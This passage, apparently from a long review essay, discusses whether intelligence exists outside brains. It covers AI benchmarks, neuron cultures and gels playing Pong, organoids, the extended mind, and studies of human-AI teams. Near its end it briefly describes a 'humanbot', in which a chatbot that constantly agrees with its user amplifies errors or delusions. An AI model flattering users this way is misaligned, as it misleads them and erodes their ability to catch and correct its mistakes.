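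Memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup and its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% without the setup at the highest effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had similarly reported in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing long records tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

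The slime moulds in Reid's U-shaped trap also did much worse when they couldn't use their own trails, but nobody concluded that the trail, rather than the slime mould, had solved the problem. In both cases the problem-solver is best described as the system together with its memory.

Other harnesses contribute more to the result. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% with it on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The people who supplied this general method, which amounts to telling the models to proceed like physicists, deserve some of the credit. A harness can also be too specific. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another, which suggests that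 it worked more like a hint for the first game than a memory.

### A proof and some experiments

The designer of each ARC game knew how to win it. An open problem in mathematics is a better test in this respect because nobody knows the solution, so it can't be in the training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s.

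The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. If removing a single line never disconnects parts of a network, it should be possible to choose a set of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces cover each edge twice. The hard part was proving that such a set exists for every network of this kind. The proof is stronger evidence of intelligence than a high score on problems with known answers, such as the 98% that OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* on FrontierMath Tier 4, a difficult mathematics test.

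The model that proved the conjecture also scored 7.78% on games that some untrained people can finish. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) call such uneven ability "jagged" intelligence in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. Some of the unevenness came from the test setup, but even triple the score would be less than a quarter of the human standard. Success at one very hard task is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do at other tasks.

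In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can design good experiments. They set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, the model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one advanced graphics chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

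A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because performance varied greatly between problems, but it lies entirely above the human standard of 1.

In a variation on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models could not check their progress in the usual way. This is the most useful part of the study for judging flexibility. It follows the design of the frog experiment that James described, in which a foot was removed. In almost every run the models built their own tests, and Claude Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. These tests were less effective than the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems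 are too few to be sure how large the drop is, and the experts always had the score.

The researchers found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 final submissions by models that they classified, or in about 1,600 further experiments. Among the human experts' submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a part. None of these introduced a new component either, so the result doesn't show a difference between the experts and the models. A clearer difference was that the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out.

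### Intelligence and autonomy

Pezzulo and Levin accept that some AI systems can meet the field's working definition, but they see large differences between these systems and organisms. They suggest measuring autonomy separately from flexibility. Autonomy is the degree to which a system sets and maintains its own goals and sustains itself. A bacterium is highly autonomous because it feeds and repairs itself, though it can solve only a few kinds of problem. A large AI model can solve many kinds but depends on people for electricity, hardware and usually its tasks.

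One of their objections is that people set an AI system's goals. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and the standard instructions for ARC-AGI-3 tell the model that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what counts as winning, but it didn't decide to play. This is an objection to the system's autonomy, not its intelligence, because James's test doesn't depend on who chose the end. An architect can show as much intelligence designing a hospital for a client as designing her own house.

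Trained AI systems also have no body to maintain, which is an objection to calling them autonomous. Living things have to keep producing the conditions for their own survival, which current models don't do. But a person with kidney failure who relies on dialysis has lost some capacity for self-maintenance without becoming less intelligent. Pezzulo and Levin themselves say that self-maintenance comes before everything else in organisms but not necessarily in artificial systems.

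The objection that models learn little after training does concern intelligence, especially as Chollet defines it. The best reply is that a trained model can learn without changing its weights, by using text it has already processed or notes it has saved. The gene-network models similarly learned without changing their connections.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns new games entirely in this way. It tries a few moves, then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out and which code might be useful again. Using a freely available language model on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team that won the competition scored 72.56%.

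This answers the objection only for short periods. The system loses what it learned if someone deletes the files, and another copy of the model benefits only if it can access them. Developers can change the weights instead, but the new training may damage old abilities. The games were also designed to take people about 20 minutes at most, so they don't test whether a system would keep improving over months in a job. Mineault and colleagues find that current tests largely fail to measure lifelong learning. Models can clearly acquire some new skills quickly, but it is much less certain that they can accumulate them.

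Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise another objection to calling AI systems intelligent in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Most of the evidence in favour of AI intelligence comes from tasks with easily checked results. A game has a winning state, a mathematician or a computer can check a proof, and TasteVal gives every submission a score.

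This is a good reason to doubt that current models are intelligent in every way that people are, but a weaker reason to deny that they are intelligent at all, since most people couldn't write an acceptable research paper either. The tests of cells and colonies also had definite results, such as whether a worm regrew its head or a swarm chose the best box. Research is open-ended partly because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking. A system that can't do that lacks some judgement, which limits its intelligence. It may also lack goals of its own, which would limit its autonomy, and we can't tell from rejected papers which of the two is missing.

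### What AI proves about neurons

One sound example is enough to show that intelligence is possible outside brains, and trained AI provides it. These systems run on chips that contain no neurons, yet they work out how to win games that nobody has explained to them, prove theorems that nobody had proved, and devise their own measure of progress when they lack one.

People built the models and wrote most of the training text, so intelligence of this kind may still arise only where brains already exist. The models show that a system can solve problems without neurons, which is what substrate independence requires, but they don't show that such a system could develop without them.

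Artificial neural networks, like the brain that inspired them, consist of many simple units whose connections change with training. Their success shows that this kind of organisation can work in silicon, but it does not support the claims about cells or sorting rules. A flatworm's tail and a list of numbers are organised quite differently, so each has to pass its own tests.

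## Living neurons wired to computers

Artificial neural networks copy only the general plan of a brain, but some engineers use real neurons. They grow the cells in a dish, connect them to a computer and give them a task. This creates a hybrid system, which joins living and engineered parts in one loop. Researchers could use it to learn how much neurons can do without a body or the structure of a brain, but only if they can separate the cells' contribution from the software's. They can't use it to show that intelligence is possible without neurons, because the system contains them.

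### A dish that plays Pong

The best-known hybrid is DishBrain, which the Australian company Cortical Labs developed with university researchers. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues described it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). They spread roughly a million brain cells over a chip covered with tiny electrodes. Some cells came from mouse embryos, and the team grew others from human stem cells. The chip connected the cells to a one-player version of the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to hit a ball back towards a wall.

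Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which electrode gave pulses, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Every hundredth of a second, the computer counted the neurons' electrical spikes in two other areas of the chip. The paddle moved up when one area was more active and down when the other was. The cells had settled on the chip at random, so their wiring was not adapted to this arrangement.

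When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the electrodes gave stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball started again in a random direction. The researchers based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, one of the team, which holds that living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. If so, a culture should come to avoid whatever leads to random pulses.

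Kagan and colleagues measured average rally length, the number of hits before a miss, and compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the rest. Rallies grew longer in both the 101 sessions with mouse cells and the 138 with human cells. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than chips with no cells, a paddle driven by random noise, and cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals. None of these controls improved, and neither did kidney cells, which don't fire.

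For human cells, the published statistics imply an average gain of about 0.9 standard deviations. If the gains followed a bell curve, about four sessions in five would have shown some improvement. But the 138 sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they weren't 138 independent tests. Human cultures also played worse than the empty chips at first, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start.

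The cultures never played well. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) report an average of about 69 rallies per session. That works out to about nine seconds of play per rally, excluding the eight seconds of feedback and pause after each miss. The cultures also seemed to start learning from scratch in each session.

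A further experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses, while others received silence after a miss and no extra pulses after a hit. For a third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved significantly during a session, so information about the ball's position wasn't enough to produce improvement.

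The results fit the free energy principle less well. The team used the disorder in the neurons' activity as a rough measure of surprise. Disorder rose after random pulses, as the theory predicts, but rose even more after silence, which led to no significant learning. Kagan and colleagues call their evidence supportive but not conclusive.

A simpler explanation, which they also discuss, is that random pulses disrupt the connections between neurons while regular pulses strengthen them. A culture would then keep changing after misses and settle down after hits. That would still be learning by trial and error, but the cells wouldn't need to predict anything.

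The experiment also lacked a control that conditioning studies use. Cultures with the usual feedback received a different amount and pattern of stimulation from the others, and this difference might have affected their play whether or not the stimulation followed a miss. An experimenter could give one culture the pulses triggered by another culture's hits and misses. If the culture receiving these copied pulses improved just as much, the link between action and feedback wouldn't matter. Kagan and colleagues suggest testing stimulation that doesn't depend on the game.

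### The argument over "sentience"

The paper's title provoked more argument than its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers objected that the evidence didn't support the original paper's terms and that its claims were oversold. They described "a widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" alongside the enthusiastic press coverage.

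Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), where they denied seeking publicity. They said they had used "sentience" in a deliberately modest, technical sense, which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They also pointed out that researchers had proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and that theirs agreed with many of them. They accepted that they had omitted some relevant earlier work, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

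The critics were right to object to the word "sentience". Most readers take it to mean the capacity to feel, and measuring rallies could not establish that. A slime mould that gets used to quinine would also meet the paper's technical definition. A plainer word, such as "responsive", would have avoided the confusion.

"Intelligence" is easier to defend, because the cultures seem to have improved a result by changing their activity. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was more cautious, calling the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". To apply James's test, the researchers could have waited until a culture improved and then swapped the two areas that moved the paddle. If the culture recovered, that would be much stronger evidence of flexible problem-solving.

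Researchers had tried to train neurons in a dish before DishBrain. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Steve Potter and colleagues connected cultures to simulated animals, and Thomas DeMarse and colleagues reported that a culture could learn to keep a simulated aircraft stable. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, from 2008, set out to study learning through the behaviour of an artificial body.

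### A gel that plays Pong

Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), at the University of Reading, reported in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* that a gel with no cells could also improve at Pong. The gel was a disc of polyacrylamide, a soft, water-filled polymer containing ions.

The researchers divided the game's screen into six regions. Whenever the ball was in a region, electrodes put 20 volts across the matching part of the gel. Ions moved towards that part and made it conduct better. Once the voltage was off, the ions spread out again much more slowly than they had gathered, so the gel kept a trace of where the ball had been. In a preliminary test, the current near a stimulated spot rose from 2 to 2.4 milliamps. It dropped when the researchers turned the voltage off, but went straight back to 2.4 when they turned it on again.

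During the game, three sensors measured the current at the top, middle and bottom of the gel. A program drew a curve through the readings and put the paddle at the curve's peak. For example, if the readings from top to bottom were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the paddle would go three-tenths of the way from the middle sensor's position to the bottom sensor's position.

Over 21 runs, the average rally increased from 4.3 to 5.1 hits in about 29 minutes, shortly before the gel began to break down. The difference is statistically significant but small. At 4.3 hits per miss, the paddle hit the ball 81% of the time, and at 5.1, it hit the ball 84% of the time. The paddle was a third of the height of the screen, so a randomly placed paddle would have hit the ball about a third of the time. Most of the gel's advantage over random placement was therefore present almost from the start.

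The apparatus probably explains much of this early success. In the preliminary test, the sensors picked up the applied voltage immediately, before the ions had time to gather. If that also happened during the game, the signal for the ball's position could have steered the paddle directly. DishBrain's software guarded against this by ignoring the neurons' activity whenever it sent a pulse.

Strong and colleagues also scrambled the match between regions of the screen and parts of the gel, and in another control they disconnected the stimulation. In both cases rallies were much shorter and didn't improve significantly, which confirms that the gel needed accurate information about the ball. But a system that learned from its hits and misses should have been able to learn the scrambled layout too, just as DishBrain's cultures had to cope with an arbitrary one. The gel couldn't, because it received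 no separate signal for a hit or a miss and only kept a fading record of where the ball had been.

The gel gives substrate independence some support, since a polymer can hold a memory of recent events, as living tissue can. The leaky-bucket model of *Stentor*'s habituation uses a similar kind of memory. But the study doesn't show that a gel can learn from consequences, as the neurons seem to have done. The University of Reading's *Hydrogel brain learns to play pong* suggests that the principles of learning in living systems may be "more universal than previously thought", but a fading memory of recent events isn't enough evidence for that.

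The study mainly shows that getting better at Pong is too easy a test. A system can improve simply by accumulating information about where the ball tends to go. *Physical Implementation of Optical Material‐Based Neural Networks Processing Enabled by Long‐Persistent Luminescence* (2026) describes a Pong player that uses another material and can play without learning anything during the game. The material glows after exposure to ultraviolet light, and the researchers set the strength of its responses by adjusting the light pulses.

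Comparisons between neurons and AI have the same problem. Khajehnejad and colleagues gave three learning algorithms 70 rallies each, about as many as a culture played in a session, and the cultures improved more. With tens of thousands of rallies, all three algorithms overtook them. The cultures learned from fewer attempts, but these algorithms start with almost no useful behaviour and are known to learn slowly. The gel might also beat the algorithms over 70 rallies of its own version of the game, but that would not show that it was the better learner.

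### Organoids and commercial machines

More recent work often uses brain organoids, small balls of tissue that develop from stem cells and have some of a brain's structure. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, a 2026 review, says researchers have demonstrated "goal-directed learning" in organoids using a closed loop, in which the tissue's activity affects the stimulation it receives next. The task was to keep a pole upright on a cart by moving the cart left or right.

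Pole-balancing is a better test than Pong because it takes more than a record of where the pole has been. The cart has to move towards the side the pole is falling to, and a late correction can make the pole fall faster. If the rule for turning spikes into movement stayed fixed and the organoid's responses improved, the organoid learned. But if a program also adjusted the training pulses according to which ones had worked, part of the improvement could be due to the program. Khajehnejad and colleagues similarly say that a closed loop is necessary for studying learning but "not sufficient on its own".

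Other researchers treat the tissue as a fixed processor. They stimulate it, record its response and train a computer to interpret the recording, an approach called reservoir computing. The tissue can be useful even if it never changes. Suppose a computer has to detect when exactly one of two signals, x and y, is on, where 1 means on and 0 means off. It can't do this just by multiplying each signal by a fixed number and adding the results. But if the tissue also produces a response, xy, that is 1 only when both signals are on, the computer can calculate x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one signal is on and 0 otherwise.

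In this example, the tissue does some of the computing but none of the learning. In a real case, described in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026), a computer classified Braille letters from organoids' responses to signals from a touch sensor. The paper states that the experiment didn't directly test whether the organoids learned. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that the improvement in such systems usually comes from the software that reads the tissue.

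Connecting neural tissue to a robot can make the tissue's contribution look larger than it is. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* (2025) describes a four-legged robot linked to brain organoids. When the robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, a computer shone a preset pattern of light on the organoid. So the sensor had found the obstacle and the engineers had chosen the signal for it before any neuron responded. A simple switch connected to the sensor could also have made the robot turn.

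Neuron-based computers are now on sale, including the CL1, which Cortical Labs launched in 2025. In a later demonstration, neurons formed part of a system that played the shooting game *Doom*. *Doom* is far more complicated than Pong, and the chip has only about 60 electrodes, so artificial neural networks converted the game into pulses and the cells' responses into button presses. Because those networks can also learn, a rising score can't show whether the neurons learned, and the software may have done most or all of the learning. Cortical Labs has an interest in the answer and also led the DishBrain studies, so tests by other laboratories would be especially useful.

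### Finding out which part learned

Some writers credit the whole system. *Cognition spaces* takes this view of these hybrids, as it does of the slime mould and its maze. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) similarly describes DishBrain's sensing, computation and adaptation as arising jointly from the culture and its interface. This is reasonable for performance, since neither part could play alone. But learning is a lasting change, and researchers can find out where in the system it took place.

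One way to tell whether the cells are learning is to stop the software from changing. The main DishBrain experiments came close to doing this. In an earlier pilot study, an algorithm tried different electrode layouts and favoured those that produced better play, so the software was learning as well as the cells. For the main experiments, the team kept one layout throughout and used no machine learning to interpret the spikes. The software still adjusted for differences in activity between the two areas that moved the paddle, but cultures that received no signals didn't improve. The improvement therefore probably came from the cells, though it is unclear whether they were responding to the consequences of their play.

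Where the software has to learn, as in *Doom*, experimenters could replace the tissue and train the software again. Using random spikes with the same average rate would test whether the neurons contribute anything. Using a fixed filter, which always responds to a given series of pulses as the untrained tissue did, would test whether the neurons need to change. If the system did just as well with the filter, the neurons would be processing signals without learning. The filter would need a short-term memory like the gel's. Otherwise, the system might do better with the tissue only because the tissue's responses take time to fade.

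DishBrain's cultures remembered little between sessions. If cultures in a *Doom*-playing system also forgot, researchers would have another way to test whether the neurons or the software had learned. They could save the trained software and reconnect it to the same culture the next day, without further training. If the system immediately played as well as before, the learning would be in the software. If it had to start again, the neurons must have held at least part of what was lost.

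## Teams of people and AI systems

Neither a culture of neurons nor its software can play Pong alone. But a person and an AI system can usually each attempt a task alone, so researchers can measure how well each would have done without the other. They can't tell from a good joint score whether the two form one problem-solving system or one is merely using the other. Philosophers were debating this question long before chatbots became common.

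### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that part of a person's thinking can take place outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second mentally but about 0.3 seconds with a button, and players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, we would count it as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently.

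Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook and does the same. Otto's notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. The argument is a form of functionalism in which the location of a mental state matters as little as the material it is made of. Clark counts an aid as part of the mind only if it is reliably available, easy to consult and more or less automatically trusted, as Otto's notebook is.

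In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa describe the "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of treating something as part of a cognitive system because it is coupled to one. They illustrate it by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give Clark's answer as "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Similarly, a nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls but isn't part of the muscle. Shapiro explains their view with a shovel, which may be essential for digging a hole but doesn't extend the digger's muscles. Adams and Aizawa also propose that thinking requires states with a meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only by social convention.

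They are right that coupling is not enough. But the argument about Otto also depends on what the notebook does, and a rock he always carried would not do the same job. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) defends the extended mind against both objections. The requirement about meaning matters less here, because the field's working definition of intelligence doesn't include it. A slime mould's trail has no meaning, conventional or otherwise, yet it helps the cell escape a trap.

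Even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the two are not a team. Millhouse and colleagues require the parts of a collective intelligence to have some ability to react to their surroundings, and a notebook has none. An AI system that can answer questions and object to mistakes is a better candidate for a teammate. Doing better than either could alone would be one sign that the system and its user are solving problems together.

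### Better than the better partner

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the human-AI combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

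The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The type of task also mattered. Combinations did 0.27 worse than the stronger partner alone when choosing between given options, and 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

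Two of the experiments, which used the same procedure and an AI that was right 73% of the time, show how this can happen. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In the other, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. If the partners' errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both teams could have done better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

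In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The review therefore mostly measures how well people take advice. It also covers few systems like today's chatbots.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, is an automated review of experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples. By October 2026 the review covered 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The review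 includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably covers few of the newest models.

People may benefit more from conversing with an AI system than from only receiving its advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16, so each pairing did better than either partner alone. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. In a second set of data, people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply, and they did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

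Both models are old, and presumably nobody prompted a model answering alone to reconsider its answers. Experimenters could have a program prompt the model to check its work as often as a person would. If the model then did as well as the person and model together, the person would have contributed little more than reminders to check.

Dividing the work may also help. In the automated review, human-AI teams did better relative to the stronger partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could decide how to divide the work. A person and a model each had a piece in a small maze, and they succeeded when either piece reached the target. On each turn, the model chose which piece would move. GPT-5.6 Sol always started with its own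 piece when its route was shorter or the two routes were equal. When the person's route was shorter, it gave the person the first move 82.5% of the time. Command R, which could solve only 22% of the mazes alone, did not base its choice on whose route was shorter.

The only human players were four of the researchers, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The partnership was also unequal. Only the model had a map of the whole maze, and whenever it gave the person the first move, it recommended a direction. The person could ignore the recommendation but otherwise moved as the model directed, so the model was arguably using the person as a tool rather than the reverse.

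An AI model that can do a task alone may not work well with others on it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks that each could complete alone. Even the strongest were far from perfect teammates, though their partners were other AI models rather than people.

### Why different errors help

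A group of people and AI systems can outperform its individual members even if they don't communicate. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had entered on an online platform, and gave the same cases to five AI models from 2023 and 2024. Each doctor or model could rank several possible diagnoses. The researchers combined the rankings by giving a first choice 1 point, a second 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on, with more weight for more accurate sources.

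Suppose two doctors and a model, all with equal weight, assess a patient who has a blood clot in the lung. One doctor's first choice is pneumonia, the other's is heart failure, and the model's is a heart attack. All three put a clot second. A first choice scores 1 and a second choice scores 1/2, so each wrong diagnosis gets 1 and the clot gets 1.5. The group gets the right answer although none of its members did. If all three had put pneumonia first, it would have scored 3 and the group would have been wrong. Combining the lists helps only if the members make different mistakes.

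Doctors and models made different mistakes. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. A doctor and a model were less likely to agree on a first choice when both were wrong than they were overall, whereas models tended to make the same errors as one another. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor.

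This is good evidence for combining judgements, but it doesn't show that the doctors and models formed one flexible problem-solver. They never responded to one another, and the formula was the same for every case. In research on insects, a vote among individuals working alone is the baseline a colony has to beat. The cases were also chosen partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

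Some of the same researchers compared this kind of independence with advice in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), using existing data from ten sets of decisions, such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. In their method, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten data sets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own judgement accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

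The method uses more human labour, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. It also may not be more accurate than the AI alone. In 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in 34, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. The second person chose correctly in 71% of the 21 cases and 47% of the 13, or about 21 cases in total, which is the same number as always siding with the AI would give. On these averages, the method mainly corrects people's reluctance to take good advice, though it did beat the AI in some of the data sets.

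Doctors will also have less to add as models improve. If a model misses 34 of 100 diagnoses and a doctor can supply 30% of those, the doctor could add about ten, but only three if a better model missed ten. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, no longer a recent model, matched or surpassed well-trained doctors on several diagnostic tasks.

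### Freestyle chess

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in Spain, each using a computer, and they drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers shortly before, so the computers apparently removed much of his advantage.

In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, in which players could use any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters with strong computers took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They were good at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding which program to rely on. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that weak players with machines and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a stronger player who used a machine less well.

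That conclusion became a popular argument for human-AI teams, but it described the programs of its time, which were excellent at calculation and still had weaknesses a person could recognise. Later programs had far fewer, and someone who overrules a leading program today is much more likely to make a mistake than correct one. In correspondence chess, where the international federation allows computer help, nearly all top-level games are now draws. A person may still help by choosing what to analyse, but this rarely changes the result.

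The amateurs' victory was nevertheless a real case of a team beating stronger individuals. This fits the 2024 review, in which combinations did best when people still had knowledge that the machine lacked. Such an advantage can disappear when the machine improves, even if the people work with it just as well as before.

### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general intelligence factor. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that human groups have one too. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and making moral judgements. A single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance between groups. A group's score on this factor was only weakly related to its members' individual intelligence,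 and more closely related to how well they read emotions from photographs of eyes and how evenly they shared the conversation.

Two papers challenged this in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence and found little support for a single factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies, in which the members' intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in the group factor. If they are right, a test of a group's intelligence mostly measures the intelligence of its members. In 2021 a team that included Woolley and Riedl analysed 1,356 groups from 22 studies and again found a general factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. The later analysis is much larger, but some of the researchers behind it made the original claim, so the question remains open.

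Riedl and Weidmann similarly found that people's ability to work with AI was partly separate from their ability to work alone. The correlation between the two was 0.64 in the group they measured best, but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was independent of ability alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew did better with it, but no better alone, which resembles Woolley's finding about reading emotions. However, Riedl and Weidmann measured this awareness in the same conversations that produced the results, and a conversation that was going well might have led people to write such messages. A separate test of awareness, taken beforehand, would be more convincing.

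### A map of pairings

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé and colleagues compare human-AI pairings by placing them in a diagram with three dimensions: how complex the AI is, how much control the person keeps, and how rich and lasting the exchange between them is. (The diagram's caption lists the complexity of human cognition instead of human control.) They divide the pairings into three classes.

- **Instrumental:** the AI is simple, the exchange is limited and the person stays in control, as with a robot vacuum cleaner.
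- **Co-operative:** both partners are capable, but they remain loosely connected and have to keep their goals compatible. Someone working with a language model is an example.
- **Integrated:** the exchange is so close that perception and decisions are spread across both partners, as they might be with a future brain implant.

In the first class, a person merely uses a machine, while the third class comes closest to a single system. The positions on the map are judgements rather than measurements, and some cases don't fit. Otto's notebook, for example, is a very simple instrument, but he consults it as constantly as Inga consults her memory.

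The most useful distinction among integrated systems is whether people can still monitor and correct the combined system. If they can, a close connection may help people catch errors quickly, but if they can't, it may amplify errors or delusions. Solé and colleagues call the second kind a "humanbot", and give the example of someone who becomes too attached to a chatbot that constantly agrees with them. They note that this can happen to people of any mental ability.

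The humanbot shows why Clark's conditions for an extended mind are difficult to extend from notebooks to chatbots. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook automatically because it contains only what he wrote in it, whereas a chatbot produces claims that its user has never checked. Someone who trusted those claims automatically would come closer to meeting Clark's conditions but would lose the ability to overrule the AI, and that ability is probably what made the people classifying birds such good partners for it.

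## Putting different systems on one scale

Researchers can compare a doctor with an AI model because both can diagnose the same patients, but they can't give the same test to a flatworm, a honeybee swarm and a language model. They study each with its own experiments, which may show that it can solve a certain problem but not whether it is more intelligent than another kind of system.

This leaves the field open to a charge of vagueness. The philosopher Fred Adams, whose criticism Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss, argues that people who say cells "learn" or "decide" have stretched these words into metaphors. A common measure would answer him well. If the same procedure scored both a worm and a robot, a claim that one was more intelligent could prove false, however anyone preferred to use the word. But the procedure would have to work for every system, and the result shouldn't depend on choices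 that another researcher could reasonably make differently.

### Universal intelligence

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions and concluded that most have a common core, the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their formula is:

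Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

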